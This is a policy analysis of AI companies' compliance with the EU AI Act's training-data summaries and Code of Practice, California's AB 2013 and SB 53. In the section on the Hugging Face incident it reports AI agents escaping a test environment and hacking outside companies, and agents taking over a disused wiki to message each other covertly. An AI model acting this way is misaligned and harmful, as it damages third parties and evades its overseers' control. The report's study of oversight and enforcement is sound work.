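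The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty applied. Some of its contents were foreseeable, since more than 430 organisations and individuals had responded to a consultation in 2024, and 111 sent comments that the Commission took into account in the final version.

A company must publish the summary by the day it puts the model on the EU market, on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

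Much of the form is easy to fill in. For text, a company ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It names each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used of the same type. If it licensed data from rightsholders, it only has to say so and state whether the licences cover text, images, audio or video. It also says whether it trained on its users' data or on the output of other AI models, and describes how it removed illegal content.

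The section on web scraping is more demanding. A company must name the crawlers it uses to collect web pages and describe how they treat paywalls and requests not to scrape. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, so a company that scraped 20 million domains would have to list 2 million. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this requirement.

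A summary can comply fully without identifying individual works or disclosing how much of the data came from each source. The bands for reporting data size are also too broad to distinguish one modern model from another, since a small open model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both fall in the top band for text.

### From five summaries to eighty

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, made the first count of published summaries. They used search engines and AI search tools, then looked by hand through model repositories, legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them.

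The five summaries found by 12 January 2026 covered Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash's Bielik, Bria AI's Bria 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The count could fairly be four, because Microsoft called its document a "data summary" and did not mention the AI Act.

Two months later, in March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published nothing that met the duty.

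By mid-July, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a post by Maynard on a personal blog, had listed summaries for 11 models from seven providers. Google, Meta and OpenAI had now published summaries, but Maynard could not find any from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. The list omitted the Bria summary that Blankvoort and colleagues had found six months earlier.

The later counts come from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the count on 7 August. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, showed 80 summaries on 2 December.

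| Date of count | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Well-known companies appearing for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | Hugging Face, Microsoft |
| By mid-July 2026 | 11 | Not counted | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | Anthropic, MiniMax, Mistral, xAI |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 | ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent |

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share of models with a summary did not rise. The lab had found summaries for 39 of the 59 models on its lists (66%) in August and for 80 of 126 (63%) in December. Companies kept releasing models, some without summaries.

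Summaries that companies did not have to publish yet also inflate the December share. At least twelve of the 80 are for Microsoft models released before August 2025, whose summaries are not due until August 2027. Without those twelve, the share is 68 of 114, or 60%. Removing Phi-4 from the August count leaves the August share at 66%.

These percentages are rough. The lab calls its list of missing models preliminary, and it may have overlooked some summaries, since it found the pages where Google, Anthropic and Mistral keep theirs partly by accident. Overlooked summaries would make the true share higher than 63%. The lab also left out some obvious models, which would make the true share lower. It doesn't list GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, as either having or lacking a summary. It also doesn't list any model from Alibaba or Moonshot, two Chinese developers it had named in August.

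Researchers may also find a summary long after the company published it. Maynard had counted Microsoft's Phi-4 family by July, but the AI Accountability Lab was still evaluating several Phi-4 models in December. Some of the apparent rise after August therefore reflects better searching. The jump from 11 to 39 around enforcement day has the same problem, because different people did the counting.

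### Which companies caught up

| Company | Summaries found by December 2026 | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 |
| ByteDance | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |

Microsoft complied early for its older models, at least in timing. It published training-data summaries for models as old as Phi-1 more than a year before it could be fined over them. It released the weights of these models for anyone to download, so it had less to lose by describing the data. The summaries may also be thin, since the one for Phi-4 got the lowest marks of the five that Blankvoort and colleagues assessed.

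Anthropic seems to have published summaries only for its newer models. The lab found none for six Claude models released from August 2025 (Opus 4.1) to February 2026 (Sonnet 4.6), but found one for every later Claude model on its lists, starting with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic may regard the earlier six as updates of Claude 4, which it released in May 2025 and whose summary is not due until 2027. This can't be confirmed from the version numbers, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also belong to the Claude 4 series by name and do have summaries.

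OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the other two versions, Sol and Terra. In August the lab could not work out why. If Sol were built on Luna with no important difference in training data, one document might cover both, but OpenAI would have to say so in the summary. Sol and Terra were still on the list of models without summaries in December, four months after enforcement began.

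Google looks worst in the table, partly because of how it publishes. It issues one summary for each family of models, such as "Gemini Pro", while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries within a family. The Commission's notice allows models to share a summary if its content would be identical for each of them and it names them all. The lab argues that Google's models differ too much to share a summary. Most of Google's 14 missing models are outside the Pro family anyway, including small, fast versions of Gemini and image, video and robotics models.

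Chinese companies changed more than the totals suggest. On 7 August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The Seoul pledge had no visible effect on most Chinese developers, so the new summaries may show the added effect of a possible fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, so these companies may also have reacted to those requests.

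### Why small projects get an A and large companies a C

Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary on 242 separate points. An evaluator gives each point 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient, and 0 if missing or unusable. Important points carry more weight, so key details about data sources count for more than the provider's name or its contact details, which are two separate points.

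Each point belongs to one of six qualities. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade covers accessibility and comprehension, and measures whether a rightsholder could act on the document. The researchers score eight sections separately and average the scores, so a long section on public datasets cannot make up for an empty one on web scraping.

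Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 87% for transparency in its layout and presentation, 4% on public datasets, and zero on both scraped data and user data. Where the company had to disclose whether it used public data, it wrote that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Overall, the document scored 33% for transparency, a D, and 25% for usefulness, an F.

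The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for Apertus scored 93% and 97%. It followed the template closely, filled in every field and marked the sections that did not apply. SpeakLeash's summary for Bielik scored 88% for transparency but only 71% for usefulness. Its lowest usefulness mark was 51%, on scraped data. It lost some transparency marks because it relied on outside papers for its list of public datasets.

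By December, OpenAI's graded summaries all had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Google's had a C+ and a C. Meta's had a C and a D+, as did most of Anthropic's. Pleias, a French developer that trains on openly licensed data, had two A+ grades. Company size does not fully explain the difference, since Nvidia got a B for transparency on its Nemotron 3 models.

The AI Accountability Lab gives examples of what the large companies leave out. Most providers disclose that they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which dated version, so website owners cannot check whether that version contains their pages. Mistral did not name its crawlers, which prevents site owners from blocking them by name. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it used them on the model in question.

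The biggest omission is the list of scraped domains. In August the lab found that no provider had disclosed which websites it crawls, although the template requires this of any company that scrapes the web. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summaries about the domains it had scraped.

The companies filled in the form but treated one of its main requirements as if a general description were enough. Outsiders can check this reinterpretation line by line.

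The grades have weaknesses. A project that trains only on public or licensed data can answer "no" to most of the hard questions and still get full marks for those sections. Bria scored 100% for transparency on scraped data and user data largely because it used neither. OpenAI and Google have far more to explain and so more chances to lose marks. The researchers also count optional fields as mandatory, to reward companies that volunteer more, so a company could obey the law and still miss an A.

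One evaluator scored each summary in the first study and a second checked the result, which is a weaker test than having two people score separately. The published figures are also inconsistent. Averaging SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness gives about 70%, but the study reports 86%. The difference between a C and a C+ means little, but the gap between an A and a C is probably real because it matches specific information missing from the summaries.

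A C does not settle whether a summary meets the legal standard, because the Commission decides whether it is "sufficiently detailed". The Commission's notice requires a summary to be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed". The AI Accountability Lab thinks most providers are trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty. A company could reply that the form encourages this because it consists largely of boxes.

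### Why companies waited

The Commission published the template too late for companies to use it on the first day. That is a good excuse for OpenAI, which released GPT-5 two weeks later, but a less convincing one for Google, which released Gemini 3 in November 2025, or Mistral, which released its third series of models in early December. When the news site Euractiv asked in January, Google and OpenAI replied that they were working on understanding the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not reply.

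The companies had published some information about their training data by then. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), written by two researchers at a European digital policy group, reproduces the relevant passages in full. OpenAI's account of GPT-5's training data is a single sentence in the system card. Mistral's is a short paragraph, though it discloses that the company trained on what people typed into its products.

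Google's passage on Gemini 3 Pro is the most revealing of the three because it suggests that Google had probably read the template and decided not to fill it in yet. The passage lists public datasets, crawled data, licensed data, user data, synthetic data and other data, which are also the template's categories. It also describes public datasets as "readily downloadable", a phrase in the template.

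Small teams published summaries in the same months, so Blankvoort and colleagues argue that well-funded companies could have done so. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Swiss AI Initiative built Apertus to be open and already had its data well documented. A large company may have to trace data that many teams collected over several years. But it could have published an incomplete summary and updated it later, and it could have answered the form's easier questions without tracing that data.

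Open Future thought the companies were "buying time" and playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. The dates fit this well. Google had no summary for Gemini 3 Pro in March, more than three months after release, but had one by mid-July. Mistral, Anthropic and xAI appear in the counts only after that. A company can fix the breach in a day by publishing the missing summary, so a company that published in July could expect to avoid a fine after keeping its data private for most of a year.

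By 2 August, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had still not published summaries for some models that were months old. If avoiding a fine had been the companies' only motive, they would have cleared the whole backlog by then. They may have judged that the Commission would start with companies that had published nothing, or they may believe those models are not covered.

Fear of lawsuits explains the content of the summaries better than their timing. The companies generally ticked boxes such as "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would not help anyone sue, and withheld more specific details. A publisher could use a list of scraped domains to see whether it has a case, and the Common Crawl version to check. The lab also found that none of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries.

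Open Future offers a different reason for the secrecy. It suspects that the leading developers all trained on nearly the same material, which was everything they could get from the public web. If so, full summaries would be almost identical and reveal no trade secrets, but they would make it hard for the companies to deny how much they had taken. Nobody can test this until at least two developers publish their domain lists.

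Some of the delay may come from doubt about which releases count as new. Around January the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models fell under the immediate duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. If a company trains an existing model further on new data, the notice requires a summary for the new version that covers only the added data. The notice does not specify whether a new version of a model from before August 2025 also gets the 2027 deadline.

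Maynard goes further and argues that the gap between companies was mostly due to timing, with the absent ones relying on the 2027 date, but this cannot be right for the main examples. Maynard lists Anthropic's Fable 5 among the models without a summary, and Anthropic released it in 2026, too late for the 2027 date to apply. Anthropic has since published a summary for it, which suggests that it did not think it could wait until 2027.

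Signing the Code of Practice made no visible difference. Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed it, and Open Future argued that this committed them to publishing summaries. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the Code as covering other duties and the template as the only guidance on summaries. Signatories therefore had the same duty to publish summaries as everyone else, and no good reason to think that the Commission's promise of leniency on Code commitments applied to that duty.

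*MÖVE* (2026), a test of 39 models for use by German public bodies, found that models from signatories scored 45% on training-data documentation, compared with 51% for other models. This is not evidence that signing made companies more secretive, because the second group included more open-weight models, whose developers tend to publish more.

### California's looser law

California's AB 2013 also requires developers to publish information about their training data. It took effect in January 2026, during the year when the EU's rules applied but could not yet be enforced. California had no such formal gap, but it did not assign any agency to enforce the law. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to depend on the state's unfair-competition law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If each undocumented model counted as one violation, a company with ten would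 face up to $25,000.

Private lawsuits are unlikely to add much pressure. Someone suing under the same statute would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, not by the use of their work in training. They could win a court order or get money back but could not collect a penalty, and a copyright claim would usually be worth more.

In early 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could not find an EU training-data summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though all three had already posted documents under California's AB 2013. By Becker's reasoning, the companies should have ignored California and hurried in Europe, where the possible fines are far larger.

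The most likely reason is that California's law is much easier to satisfy. Legislators weakened it as it went through the Assembly and Senate in 2024. They changed the required "description" of datasets to a "high-level summary", let developers give the number of data points as a general range, and limited the law to generative AI. They also provided no template, so nobody can point to a field that a company left blank.

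OpenAI met this requirement with a California statement that lists public data, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It had used nearly the same wording in the GPT-5 system card five months earlier, before the law took effect. The California statement adds that OpenAI uses synthetic data and takes steps to reduce personal information. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including advertising, Search, YouTube and Gemini, though it acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material.

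So companies published promptly where they could reuse a paragraph but waited where they had to fill in a detailed form. The size of the fine seems to have mattered less than what they would have to reveal. This is only one comparison, and California's attorney general could act from the first day, which may also have encouraged companies to post something.

xAI challenged the law in court. In December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect, it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and asked a federal court to declare the law invalid and block it. xAI argued that the law would make it give up trade secrets and would unconstitutionally compel it to speak. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

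By August xAI had published a summary for Grok in Europe, on a form that requires more detail about web scraping than California does. The lab gave xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 a C for both transparency and usefulness. It also noted in August that the section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. xAI seems to have filled in the European form without revealing its trade secrets.

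## Europe's safety duties in the year without enforcement powers

Companies have to publish their training-data summaries, so anyone can see when one is missing. Under the EU's heavier duties, which apply to models with systemic risk, companies mostly write documents that only the AI Office reads. To judge how companies handled these duties between August 2025 and August 2026, outsiders have to rely on the Commission's own account, the documents companies chose to publish, and one serious incident in July 2026.

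### What the largest developers owed

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, but they warned in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

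The Act states these companies' duties in a few lines, and the Code turns them into procedures with dates.

| Duty | What a company that signed the Code has to do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold | The Commission |
| Safety framework | Finish it within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release | The AI Office, in full, within five business days |
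| Model report | Write it before release and keep it up to date | The AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Report a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Security | Set a goal that names the kinds of attacker it will keep out, and protect the model's weights until it publishes or deletes them | The AI Office |

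The most important duty is the model report, in which a company has to justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and describe what would make that justification fail. The company also has to explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

Signatories of the Code promised to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The promise makes no exception for what rivals do, whereas OpenAI added such an exception to its own framework in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, but it was still bound by the Code's promise in Europe. Each company decides what counts as acceptable, though the Code limits that freedom a little by requiring measurable levels of capability for the main risks.

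The security duty has a large exemption. A company does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, so its duty to protect an ageing model ends when a more capable open model appears.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright and safety. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

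xAI signed only the safety chapter. It announced in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. A company that simply wanted to avoid work would have chosen differently, since the safety chapter is the most demanding of the three. xAI seems to have been more worried about disclosing its data, which is also what it later fought over in California.

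Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta still has the same legal duties as companies that signed the Code. The European Commission expects companies that don't sign to report what they have done instead, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may ask them more often for access to their models. Refusing to sign therefore probably saved Meta little paperwork, but it left Meta free to argue, in court if necessary, that the Act requires less than the Code.

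The Commission also promised leniency to signatories that were slow to carry out every commitment, and gave cybersecurity as an example of work that takes time. It could not fine anyone that year, so the promise mattered mainly as a hint that it would not hold a slow start against signatories later. Signatories could withdraw at any time, but all six large developers were still signatories when enforcement began.

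### Testing the Commission's account

The European Commission describes the year as fairly successful. It says most of the relevant providers signed the Code "and are implementing" it. The AI Office received information from them and held technical compliance dialogues to improve how they assess and reduce risk.

The claim that most of the covered companies signed is plausible. Seven well-known developers of advanced models, including xAI, signed the safety chapter. If the Code's chairs were right that the duties cover 5 to 15 companies, those seven are a majority unless the number is 14 or 15.

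It is much harder to check whether the companies are implementing the Code. The Commission has not published who took part in the dialogues, what they discussed or what any company changed as a result. Until August 2026 the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, as Christoph points out, so it depended on what they were willing to share.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently in May 2026, when European officials were worried about new models that were good at hacking. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had not yet discussed access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had declined the previous week to meet members of the European Parliament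 and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

At that point, Anthropic did not have to hand over a model on request. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. OpenAI volunteered something the Commission could not yet demand, which also made a good impression while Anthropic was under pressure.

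In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit the Code, and xAI issued a new framework that took effect on 30 June. Both came within three months of enforcement, which suggests that the companies put off publishing, if not the work itself. METR's list of frameworks showed no update from Amazon, Cohere or Microsoft, although all three signed the Code, which calls for companies with systemic-risk models to review their frameworks every year. They may have sent the AI Office a newer, unpublished document.

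Under the Code, companies are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. The closest public equivalent to a model report is a system card, which large developers were already publishing before the duty existed. A system card can include test results without an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and that argument would be the most informative part of a model report for outsiders.

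Outside assessment is also hard to verify. Signatories have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. They also have to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, so outsiders can at least check that these exist. The Code also covers access to the model's reasoning, because evaluators would have trouble doing this work if a company could withhold it.

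The Commission's later actions suggest that it was not satisfied. Just before enforcement began, Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) reported that the AI Office was expected to start with issues "widespread among all providers", such as safety and security. That autumn, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It had found the documents that the two companies volunteered about their incidents insufficient.

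The rules may be partly to blame. Commitment 8 of the Code requires companies to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who independently checks the work. In October 2026, almost fifteen months after the duties began, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of that commitment. The analysis found that this division of responsibilities needed more clarification than the rest of the commitment. A company that divided these responsibilities incorrectly in 2025 therefore had a reasonable excuse.

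The AI Office also had few people to check companies' claims. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The chairs had called for a safety team of 100. If their estimate of 5 to 15 companies is right, the team had between two and eight people for each company. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained in a November 2026 open letter that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations.

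The Commission's account is therefore probably accurate, but it describes things a company can easily do. Signing a code and attending meetings are not evidence that a company changed how it tests or protects its models.

### How much of the Code companies were already doing

Before the duties began, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's third draft with existing practice. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages matching each safety measure in the draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the results as *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code came out.

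The drafters evidently based much of the Code on what some companies already said they did, so compliance on the first day is weak evidence that the rule changed anything.

Even if the Code only collected the best existing practices, it would have required nearly every company to improve. If exactly five of twelve companies follow each measure, for example, the average company follows 42% of the measures and has to add the rest. In SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks, even the highest-scoring companies lacked practices that others had already adopted.

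The mapping may also make companies look closer to compliance than they were. Stelling and colleagues warn that it does not indicate legal compliance, and a relevant passage might cover only part of a measure or describe something the company did not do. They also worked from a draft, which differs from the final text.

Some parts of the Code clearly went beyond what companies had promised. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Under the Code, a company normally cannot delay or block publication of these findings for more than 30 business days, and it cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. The Code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk.

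Google provides some of the best public evidence of a company moving towards compliance. Providers of models with systemic risk have to address harmful manipulation, among other risks, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in September 2025, a month after the duty began. Google may have planned the change anyway. OpenAI signed the same Code after dropping persuasion from its main framework in April 2025, though it could be covering manipulation in its filings with the AI Office.

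The drafters gave companies more discretion over security. The Code requires each company's security goal to cover insiders, but the company decides how sophisticated an insider to plan for, as long as it meets a list of minimum protections. Anthropic had narrowed its protection against theft by employees in May 2025, two months before the final Code was published. It could probably keep that narrower standard and still argue that it complied.

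### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August, twelve days later.

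On 31 July, an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests.

The official gave no date for either notification. The Code's five-day deadline starts when a company learns that its model was involved, and OpenAI had not said when it learned this. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the date of the attack. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

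Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). This could be true of the Parliament even though OpenAI had told the Commission, because companies report incidents to the AI Office in confidence and members of the Parliament have no automatic right to see the reports. Stan's article appeared three days before officials said publicly that OpenAI had informed them. Until then, OpenAI's blog post was the only account most people in Europe had, and a small-business group, the Digital SME Alliance, described Europe's response as "silence".

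Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably did not, because its evaluation was internal. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on sale. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view of this incident but warns that companies may not have to report future ones.

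Whether the Act covers the incident may depend on which model did what. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released, but Stan reports that two models took part, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the whole incident fell outside the Act. The Code also covers risks during development, which Küsters interprets as going further than the Act. That gives some support to Meta's complaint about the Code, although a rule that applied to dangerous models only after their release would not cover incidents like this one.

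OpenAI told the Commission before anyone could impose a fine, which counts as early compliance if the duty applied. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long, and the Commission was about to gain the power to demand the details.

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents makes its record look less consistent. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a disused German wiki for about two months and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this publicly only on 5 September. It also filed an incident report, but the Commission refused to say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about the other incident, known as RubyGems, but had filed no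 formal report by September.

OpenAI argued that the industry has no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour, according to PYMNTS. That is only partly true in Europe, where the Commission had published a form for reporting serious incidents in November 2025, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. But the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be, and nobody had shown that the agents on the wiki caused measurable harm. Both a company that wants to report as little as possible and one that honestly does not know what to file can cite that uncertainty.

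### The high-risk deadline that moved

The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and making sure a person can oversee the system. They apply to far more companies than the duties for general-purpose models do.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Regnier replied that there would be no pause and no grace period.

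Four months later the Commission proposed a delay, but only for high-risk systems. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, so many companies could not have known exactly what to build. The Parliament and member states agreed on the amending law, the AI Omnibus, in May 2026. It moved the deadline for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

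For general-purpose models, the agreement left the deadline alone and strengthened the AI Office's powers, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026).

A company that had prepared early for the high-risk rules lost money compared with one that waited. For example, a bank that was ready in August 2026, with a compliance programme costing €3 million a year, would have spent €4 million by December 2027 on duties that did not yet apply. It may also have to redo some of the work when the standards arrive. The bank may make fewer lending mistakes as a result of the programme, but its managers will find it harder to argue for early preparation next time.

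The general-purpose deadline held, unlike the high-risk one. The authorities were also readier for it. The Commission had published the Code and its guidelines before the general-purpose duties began, though only by a few weeks, whereas companies were still waiting for the high-risk standards. For a company trying to guess whether a deadline will hold, officials' progress on their own work is probably a better guide than their promises not to move the date.

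Mistral prepared for both outcomes. It signed the letter asking for a pause and then, within weeks, signed the Code.

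## California's SB 53 and the laws that follow it, 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and California's attorney general has been able to enforce it since that day. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it on 29 September 2025, which gave companies three months to prepare. Unlike in Europe, companies risked a penalty from the first day, though nobody could tell how likely one was. By early December 2026 the state had announced no penalty under the law.

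### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| What a large developer has to do | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | From 1 January 2026, with a review every year | The public |
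| Publish any important change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | By the day of release | The public |
| Summarise the catastrophic risks of using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services or, in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |

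The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and its use of outside assessors. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a weak framework can satisfy the law if it covers all ten subjects and the company does what it promised.

The transparency report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in a specified way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

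Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company has a defence for a misleading statement about its safety work if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defence covers only statements, so a company that breaks its own framework after honestly misreading it has still broken the law, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

SB 53 does not require independent checks of a company's claims. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly.

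### What companies had ready in January

Large developers had little new to publish on 1 January, because legislators had based SB 53 on documents that these companies already produced. The bill's findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. A system card also counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Prompt compliance therefore reveals little about the law's effect, as with the EU's Code of Practice.

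OpenAI did not publish its separate legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, until May. Before then, its Preparedness Framework from April 2025 was apparently the document that counted under SB 53.

The public cannot see how companies meet most of SB 53's newer requirements. Summaries of internal risks, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly reports with anonymised totals for incidents and whistleblowing. Outsiders will learn roughly how many incidents companies reported, but not which companies reported them or which reported none.

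*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by a team under Scott Singer, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies know most about the technology, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies then verify. In November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues still described California as starting to implement it. Open questions included which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They concluded that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

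The team had close links to the people it was writing about. One member has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. The report's conclusion suggests that the state has so far trusted companies more than it has checked their compliance. Until officials settle how detailed a framework must be, a company takes little legal risk by writing a vague one.

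### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The model had succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

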